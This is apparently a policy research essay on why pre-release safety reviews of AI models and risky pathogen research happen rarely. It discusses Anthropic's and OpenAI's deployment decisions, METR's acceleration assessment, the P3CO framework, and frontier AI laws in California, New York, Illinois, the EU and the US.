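In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

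The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic gave up some sales during the restriction, and some Fable users now get weaker help than they asked for, but defenders got a head start. If Epoch AI was right about the trend, other developers would probably have caught up within the year, so a longer restriction would have given defenders several more months at most.

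It is less clear that a rule required any of this. The thresholds that Williams and Freund describe in the 2026 policy cover chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's leaders seem to have restricted Mythos Preview on their own judgement after seeing what it could do. That was arguably right, but less cautious leaders with the same test results could have released the model to everyone.

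OpenAI's clearest delays are its August 2026 pause on some of GPT-6 Astra's training and its July 2025 postponement of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Altman postponed gpt-oss because the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It concluded that even these versions fell short of its High threshold, and released the model on 5 August 2025. The delay lasted a few weeks, and the tests apparently supported the release rather than changing it.

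### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most recent case is unusual because a company announced that it had reached a threshold, yet no deployment is known to have changed. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on observations of its current models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

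The policy sets two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which the company relied on, is an observed or expected doubling of the pace at which its models improve. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

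Allowing an expected doubling makes sense because benchmark results come in after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. In an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation unless the company publishes its forecasts. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

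Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to pursue certain goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. These include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and assessing models' alignment more systematically. Another goal was internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of that goal, limited to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October, five weeks before the company declared the threshold met.

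None of these steps requires Anthropic to delay a model. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, but when Anthropic crossed the threshold two months later, its rule did not require the company to do so.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. This is consistent with the filing, which is about where the company expects its research to go. But it also means the threshold gave Anthropic no reason to hold back the model.

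Anthropic may have made the announcement as much because of investors as because of the safety policy. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, and Anthropic revised the relevant passage twice in about two weeks. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR also published its own assessment on 5 November, between the two revisions.

### What METR found

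The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

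Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

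A doubling on METR's measure doesn't necessarily meet Anthropic's threshold, because under its policy the company also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it had made without much help from AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rose by 8 points a year in METR's comparison period but by 10 in Anthropic's fastest earlier period. A current rise of 16 points a year would be double the first pace but only 1.6 times the second. METR noted that slow progress before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger.

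Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If that computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find.

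Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally.

METR also criticised how Anthropic had described the acceleration in its August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close Anthropic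 was to its own threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The two organisations disagreed about how near the models were to the threshold, not about whether they were safe to use. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

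METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. The review was useful, but METR published it in May, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

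Readers can't fully check METR's work either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

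### Which cases the public hears about

| Case | Effect on deployment | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian projectiles | Guidelines for users | Legal review, backed by tests |
| Blinding lasers | Ban | Pentagon policy, then a treaty |
| Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards | Anthropic's policy |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected users only | Anthropic's leaders |
| gpt-oss | Delay of a few weeks | OpenAI's leaders |
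| AI-accelerated research | None known | Threshold met, but no rule to delay |

Except for the ban on blinding lasers, every change in the table let the deployment go ahead in some form. Safety distances, classifiers and short delays are much easier to accept than a rejection, and in each case the reviewers or leaders could offer a workable alternative. The Opus 4 case is the only one where a company's written rule clearly prohibited a release on the old terms. None of the cases shows what an AI company would do if its reviewers found a serious danger that no available safeguard could reduce.

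Companies also choose which of these cases to publicise. Holding back a model because it is too good at hacking advertises how capable the model is, and the title of Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview suggests that some people suspected hype. A company has no such reason to announce that its staff asked for a safeguard and its leaders refused. The public record could therefore overrepresent the cases that flatter companies.

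Anthropic has published some unflattering facts, such as the classifier gap. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. Anthropic still decided what to include in its own report.

The selection may also hide successful reviews. METR's data included models that Anthropic used internally and, according to Brinsa, never released. A safety review might have stopped one of them, or Anthropic might have had a better model ready a few weeks later.

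## Why do organisations avoid reviews they have agreed to?

The people who have to refer a project for review usually lose time by doing so and seldom suffer if they don't. This explains much of why reviews are rare, but not why some governments review their weapons even though nobody checks. Reviews may also be rare because the rule deters people from starting risky projects, rather than because organisations avoid review.

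### When it pays to refer

Suppose a team cares only about its own costs. If it refers its project, it bears the cost of the delay, D, and gains any benefit that approval brings, B, such as a customer's trust. If it stays silent, it pays a penalty, F, but only if someone finds out, which has probability p. The team refers the project if

D − B < p × F

Suppose the delay from a review costs 10 million, approval brings no benefit, and the penalty for being caught skipping the review is 50 million. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected penalty is 1 million, so the team doesn't refer its project for review. If the chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 25 million, so the team refers it. Referral becomes the less expensive choice once the chance of discovery passes 20%, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 10 million cost of delay.

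Better detection isn't the only way to get there. Each row of the table changes one figure and leaves the others alone.

| Change (invented figures, in millions) | Net cost of referring | Expected penalty | Does the team refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | No |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| Penalty rises to 600 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| A faster review cuts the cost of delay to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
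| Approval is worth 9.5 to the team | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

Switzerland's procurement rule is an extreme example of the last row. Officials there can't complete a purchase without legal confirmation, so the whole contract depends on approval.

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that the reviewers reject the project. Suppose the project is worth 100 million and a rejection would destroy all of that value. A 1% chance of rejection raises the expected cost of referring a safe project from 10 million to 11 million. A 30% chance raises it to 40 million for a dangerous one. Even with a 50% chance of discovery, the expected penalty for not referring is only 25 million, so the safe team refers its project and the dangerous team doesn't. If every referred project is like the safe one, the reviewers approve 99% of them. A review process can therefore run often and stop almost nothing because teams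 don't refer the dangerous projects it was meant to catch.

The model also treats a team and its employer as a single decision-maker. In practice, the team misses its launch date if it refers its work for review, while the company bears the fine or bad publicity if the team doesn't, perhaps years later, when the team's members may have left. A penalty that looks large to the company can therefore be close to zero for the people who decide whether to refer.

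Some people follow rules without weighing the expected penalty. Mira Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, by her account, and nothing suggests that she feared a penalty. The Article 36 record is even harder to explain by penalties. No inspector checks whether states review their weapons, and states that don't are not fined, so the expected penalty is about zero. Yet some twenty states say they have a review procedure. A few may have one to avoid paying for weapons they are not allowed to use, but habit and respect for the law are probably at least as important.

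Some organisations break rules without weighing the penalty. There is no sign that Microsoft considered one before it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India. A larger fine will not deter a team that doesn't realise the rule applies to it.

### Organisations that think they are complying

For decades, sociologists have studied organisations that don't follow their own procedures, mostly in schools, workplaces and the space programme. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them to. Having the procedure earns trust and money whether or not it improves the work. If it gets in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper, lets people carry on as before, and avoids close inspection, which would show that the procedure isn't being followed. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can happen without anyone being cynical,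 because the people who wrote the procedure and the people who ignore it may never meet.

Decoupling fits the five states whose compliance with Article 36 is supported by little more than their own statements. It also fits the Pentagon's Responsible AI council, which continued to exist but didn't meet for most of a year. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4, where a written policy changed the safeguards on a product that Anthropic was about to sell, or the Belgian projectiles, where the review led specialists to run tests. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is also hard for the theory to explain. A company that only wanted to appear committed to pausing could have kept the text and quietly ignored it, but Anthropic deleted the commitment publicly and accepted the criticism that followed.

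From 1992 onwards, Lauren Edelman published work on what happens when a rule is vague. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without specifying what an employer had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges gradually accepted these as evidence of compliance, even where they did little for employees. As a result, the employers the law was supposed to control shaped much of what it meant in practice.

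In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what "long-range autonomy", "frontier model" or "experimental" meant for its duties. Governments that read "means of warfare" narrowly are doing much the same with Article 36. So far the AI cases match only the first half of Edelman's account, because no court is known to have accepted a company's reading. GPT-6 Astra is a clear counterexample, because OpenAI applied the Critical label when a narrower reading was available. The India test also fits poorly, because nobody interpreted the rule as exempting the test and the board simply wasn't told.

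Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how exceptions become normal. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. When boosters came back with damaged seals, engineers studied the damage, concluded there was still enough safety margin, and let the shuttle fly again. Each successful flight made the next exception easier to accept. In January 1986 engineers at the manufacturer advised against launching in cold weather, their managers overruled them, and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan found surprisingly little rule-breaking, since NASA had held its reviews and its managers had formally waived the launch restrictions.

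The theory therefore explains reviews that run and stop nothing better than it explains reviews that never run. It requires a series of exceptions that each turned out well, and the public record on weapons and AI consists mostly of single incidents. The India test may have set a bad precedent, but one missed review doesn't establish a pattern. The Pentagon's waiver notices to Congress could eventually reveal one. Repeated waivers for the same kind of weapon, with a weaker rationale each time, would closely resemble the case of the shuttle's seals.

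### Four projects in seven years

These explanations should be tested outside weapons and AI. A suitable case is the review that the US health department ran from 2017 for experiments that could make dangerous germs more dangerous.

The controversy began in 2012, when two research groups published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the US government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, identified 21 projects that contained such experiments.

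In December 2017 the department replaced the pause with a framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). It covered laboratory-enhanced germs that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It left out natural strains, surveillance and vaccine production. The agency that wanted to fund a project had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a germ. If so, it referred the project to a group of officials from across the department, who weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. The funding agency made the final decision and did not have to follow the group's advice.

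Only four projects ever reached the group, according to *Research Reviews* by ASPR, the part of the department that coordinated the reviews. All four came through NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. NIAID referred them in 2018, the group recommended changes, and funding resumed in 2019 with the changes written into the terms. NIAID funded a third project, referred in 2019, but without its risky part. It refused to fund the fourth, from 2024.

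The official accounts of the third project differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found it acceptable with extra precautions, while ASPR now lists the risky part as unacceptable as proposed. Both agencies say NIAID never funded that part.

So the review rarely happened, but each one was followed by a change or a refusal. The pattern was the reverse at the Food and Drug Administration, which is in the same department but has its own procedures for pathogen research. Its officials told GAO that the agency had not turned down any project because of its risks (*High Risk Research*, 2026).

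None of the four cases NIAID sent for review was approved without changes. If NIAID had been sending every doubtful case, some should have been approved as they stood, so it seems to have sent only the most obvious ones. But four is a very small number, and the reviewers may have been in the habit of asking for changes.

### Why so few projects reached the reviewers

The referral model predicts few reviews here, because NIAID wanted the research it was supposed to refer, the reviewers could examine only what a funding agency sent them, and the framework mainly meant delay for NIAID. The model would also predict the two exceptions from 2018. Those projects were already on the list of paused work, so NIAID could hardly have restarted them without anyone noticing.

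But the more basic problem GAO found was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Under the first reading, an experiment with a 40% chance of producing a pandemic germ would not need review. That is absurd for a rule about pandemics, where even a 1% chance would matter, but an honest official could have reached that conclusion. This is close to what Edelman described, with a funding agency instead of an employer.

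NIH officials disagreed and told GAO's auditors that the criteria were well defined and adequate. NIAID had also told its staff in written guidance to err on the side of including doubtful cases, and it had a committee to check what individual officers flagged. GAO reasonably took the guidance as a sign that the framework was unclear, but the guidance is also evidence that NIAID was not simply trying to keep projects from reviewers. Officials at the health department itself accepted that more clarity would help. By December 2025, nearly three years after the auditors recommended a standard, the department still hadn't adopted one.

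Incompetence, or at least neglect, could explain as much as self-interest. In *Statement for the Record*, Parker (2024) told a Senate committee that the six-page policy had come without an implementation directive, full guidelines, public criteria for identifying relevant projects, or money. Parker, who spent decades in military and civilian biodefence, thought these gaps "may partially explain" the low number of referrals. The White House addressed its guidance to every department that funds such work, but only the health department adopted a review, whereas Meyer and Rowan would have expected more departments to adopt one for show.

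Critics also objected that the department didn't publish the reviewers' names or qualifications, or explain how they applied their criteria. Its officials answered that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, and that applicants needed confidentiality. The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but not much of a reason to withhold the number of proposals that NIAID's committee considered and decided not to refer, which outsiders would most like to know.

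Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the wider system in *Prepared Statement of Carrie D. Wolinetz*, telling the same committee that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world. Wolinetz acknowledged that an older, related policy on research that others could misuse covered only 15 germs and toxins. This allowed "checkbox compliance", since anyone working with something else could ignore the policy. But it also made scientists and institutions consider an experiment's risks before starting. Counting refused projects doesn't measure that benefit, because the policy was never designed to stop experiments.

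### Perhaps the rule worked

The P3CO framework may have had so few cases because scientists stopped proposing work that needed review. According to GAO, NIAID's procedures had its committee tell researchers whose proposals needed departmental review that they could go ahead with the review, change or remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Anyone who removed the risky experiment at that point would have made the project safer, but it would not have been counted among the four cases. The same may be true of some semi-autonomous weapons.

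Researchers had good reasons to choose less risky projects. The two bird flu projects that NIAID referred for review in 2018 had been waiting since 2014. Most of that delay came from the pause rather than the review, but a young scientist choosing a topic would not have cared about the difference. Many pathogens can be studied without making them more dangerous, and a less risky project could start at once.

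There may never have been many cases to review. Before the framework existed, the department considered special reviews for H5N1 grants. At the time, NIH official Amy Patterson said there had been just four or five proposals to make the virus more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts, according to The Scientist. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that, as of September 2022, it had received no requests to fund work involving enhanced pandemic pathogens.

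Critics could cite larger numbers, but none is conclusive. NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that used the most tightly regulated germs and toxins, but most presumably didn't involve making a germ more dangerous. The 21 projects from the 2014 pause are a better comparison, though the pause covered a wider range of experiments than the later framework. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects under a still broader definition. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The counts of 21, four and 40 probably reflect changes in the definition more than changes in the research.

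A review that teams can easily avoid, though, will deter mainly the honest ones, unless something other than the penalty holds the rest back. The referral model helps to show why. Suppose a risky design is worth 8 million more to a team than a safe one, and review would cost 10 million. A team that always obeys the rule will choose the safe design. A team willing to skip the review, at an expected penalty of 1 million, comes out 7 million ahead with the risky one. The rule deters the second team only if the expected penalty is more than 8 million.

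Under P3CO, a researcher couldn't skip the review alone, because scientists needed the department's money and NIAID staff read every proposal before paying. Deterrence is therefore fairly plausible for researchers. It is less plausible for NIAID, which could have decided on its own not to refer a project. For an armed service that classifies its own weapons, deterrence depends on how seriously its officers take the directive.

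Deterrence is a less plausible explanation for missing reviews of frontier models. A virologist can often answer a question with a milder virus, but an AI company is trying to build a more capable model, and succeeding triggers the capability threshold. Making a model much better at programming while keeping it bad at hacking would be difficult. A safety framework can give a company a reason to prepare safeguards early, as Anthropic did before Opus 4, but the company is unlikely to build a weaker model because of it.

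### What replaced the framework

A broader policy, issued in May 2024 with 36 pages of text and 85 of guidance, was supposed to replace P3CO a year later. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and NIH suspended the affected research. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026.

The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This covers seven kinds of enhancement, such as making a germ more transmissible, if the work could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review research that might lead to one of these outcomes. Research meets this test if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". That wording is still vague, but it can't be read as making a 40% chance acceptable.

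Several of the changes look as if they were based on the referral model. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the research falls under the policy, and the university must certify that the answer is correct. The review body receives both positive and negative answers and may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. If an answer is false, the scientist or the whole institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The body should normally finish a review within 90 days and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

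A laboratory with 2 million a year in federal funding (another invented figure) would lose 10 million from a five-year ban and about half a million from a 90-day delay. If auditors check a quarter of the negative answers and recognise every false one, the expected penalty is 2.5 million, so the laboratory would lose less by referring its work for review. If they recognise only one false answer in ten, the expected penalty falls to 250,000, and the laboratory would lose less by staying silent. Much therefore depends on how good the auditors are, and there may be no audits at all, since the policy permits but does not require them. The university has more at stake because it might lose hundreds of millions. Making it liable gives it a reason to check its own scientists, which P3CO never did.

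The ban also gives scientists a stronger reason not to answer honestly. Under P3CO, a scientist who admitted that an experiment was risky faced a delay and probably some changes. Now the reviewers may decide that the ban covers the work. As with the dangerous project in the model, a referral could do the most damage to the scientists who have the most to hide.

The policy may deter too much research. The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says it could turn out either too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网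 reports. If the policy wrongly deters scientists from useful and fairly safe work on tuberculosis, there will be few reviews.

CIDRAP reported in July that the government planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the review body and that further details will follow. It has posted no reviews under the new policy.

### Telling avoidance from deterrence

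Reviews may be rare because organisations avoid them, or because the rule deters people from including risky features in their projects. An auditor could test which explanation is right by examining the projects that nobody referred for review. If organisations are avoiding review, some of those projects will meet the trigger. If the rule is deterring people, the projects will be safe, and their files will include earlier drafts that still contain the risky part.

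As well as reading the drafts, an auditor would have to compare the proposals with the laboratory notebooks and published papers, because a scientist can delete a sentence from a proposal and do the experiment anyway.

Changes in the rules can also help distinguish avoidance from deterrence. If organisations have been avoiding review, referrals should jump when audits begin, while the research stays much the same. If the rules have been deterring risky work, auditors should find little, and new risky projects should appear when a rule is relaxed. The Pentagon relaxed its rule in 2023 by exempting weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If the armed services had been holding back from building these weapons, the designs should date from after the exemption. If they had been building them without review, the designs will be older. The 2026 pathogen policy is less useful for telling the two apart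 because it changed the definition, the penalty and the audits at once, and also banned some of the research.

For P3CO, the most likely explanation is that there were few cases to begin with, some researchers dropped their riskier experiments, and NIAID's staff missed a few projects because the standard was unclear. Outside experts could check the last part fairly easily by applying the 2017 definition to one year's 250 or so projects on the most tightly regulated germs. Reading all 250 would be better than sampling 100 at random. If none of the 100 qualified, the experts could be 95% confident only that no more than five of the 250 did, and five is more than the reviewers saw in the whole time the framework existed.

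## Which laws require review of frontier models before release?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California and the EU require developers to assess their models and document the results, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The clearest case of a government holding back a release came in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any law on AI review.

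| Rule | Must a review happen before release? | Who conducts it? | Can it stop the release? | Penalty for skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the company's framework promises one | The company | Only if the framework provides for it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Much as in California | The company | Much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
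| Illinois SB 315 (2027) | Much as in California | The company, with outside audits from 2028 | The audits are yearly, not tied to a release | Breach of state law |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The company | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of June 2026 | No | The National Security Agency and others | Not under the order | None |

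### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and comply with" a published safety framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and considers both when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company can hardly describe this without committing to some kind of review, which the law then requires it to carry out.

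The company still chooses the thresholds, the reviewers and the consequences of a bad result. It breaks the law if it promises a strict review and skips part of it, but not if it promises a weak review and carries it out, so companies have a reason to promise less. The Office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, accurately presented it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, but companies can rewrite those commitments without anyone's permission. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

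The law also requires a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the report may be published "concurrently with" deployment, so the public may have no time to read it first. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish one, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

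SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), so a company can't avoid the required report by calling a model "experimental" or "not a frontier model". If Gemini 2.5 Pro had met that threshold and been released in 2026, Google would probably have violated the law by publishing the model card three weeks late.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, as the less strict successor. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but the version that takes effect in January appears to omit it.

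According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York has already opened registration for these developers. Developers report incidents after a harm or near miss, so a shorter deadline doesn't make a review before release more likely.

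Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to do so. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a review it promised. But the auditor might not examine how the company approved a model until almost a year after its release, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

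The fines are small compared with large developers' revenue. SB 53 treats a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. If a review delayed all of a company's sales by two days, skipping it would be cheaper even if the company were certain to be caught. But delaying one model costs much less than delaying all sales, and a company caught breaking the law also risks bad publicity, further violations and private lawsuits.

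California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no known penalty. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may not settle what the law requires before a release, because the break-in did not involve one.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

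A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to releasing a model only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The office does not have to approve the report, and the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, but it must still comply with the Act and can show that it does in another way.

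Once a model is on the market, the Commission has more power over it than any American state does. It can demand documents, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or about eleven days' revenue, so skipping a one-week review is not worth the risk if discovery is likely.

Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. No fine or withdrawal of a frontier model appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence of leniency because the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

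CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus exists, but it is about making companies explain their decisions, which governments have mostly left to them.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The federal scheme is voluntary and covers only models' hacking abilities. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model crosses that threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

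The order has officials design a framework in which a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two may then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30-day period comes before release to "other trusted partners", though many summaries say it comes before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

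The developer therefore decides whether to refer a model, as with the Pentagon's senior review. Because the tests are classified, a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold until it asks. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

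President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked parts of the text. He said the United States was ahead of China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). He had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

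The main change was to shorten the government's access from 90 days to 30. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR called this a "minor win" for the industry and found the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* welcomed the shorter period because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, but predicted that every frontier company would have to take part regardless of how the order was described.

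### Two companies find out how voluntary it is

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the American public lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate the two groups. On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public, so the block on Fable was temporary.

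The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the release somewhat, but it had not expected a limit of around 20 partners, each approved by the government, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI itself said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

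The limited preview began on 26 June. On 8 July the administration told OpenAI it could go ahead, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day. The request delayed public access by thirteen days. It isn't known what officials tested in that time, or whether they found anything.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own restriction voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The think tank has the better argument about how much choice OpenAI had, because a company can't easily refuse a government request just after the government has taken a rival's product off the market.

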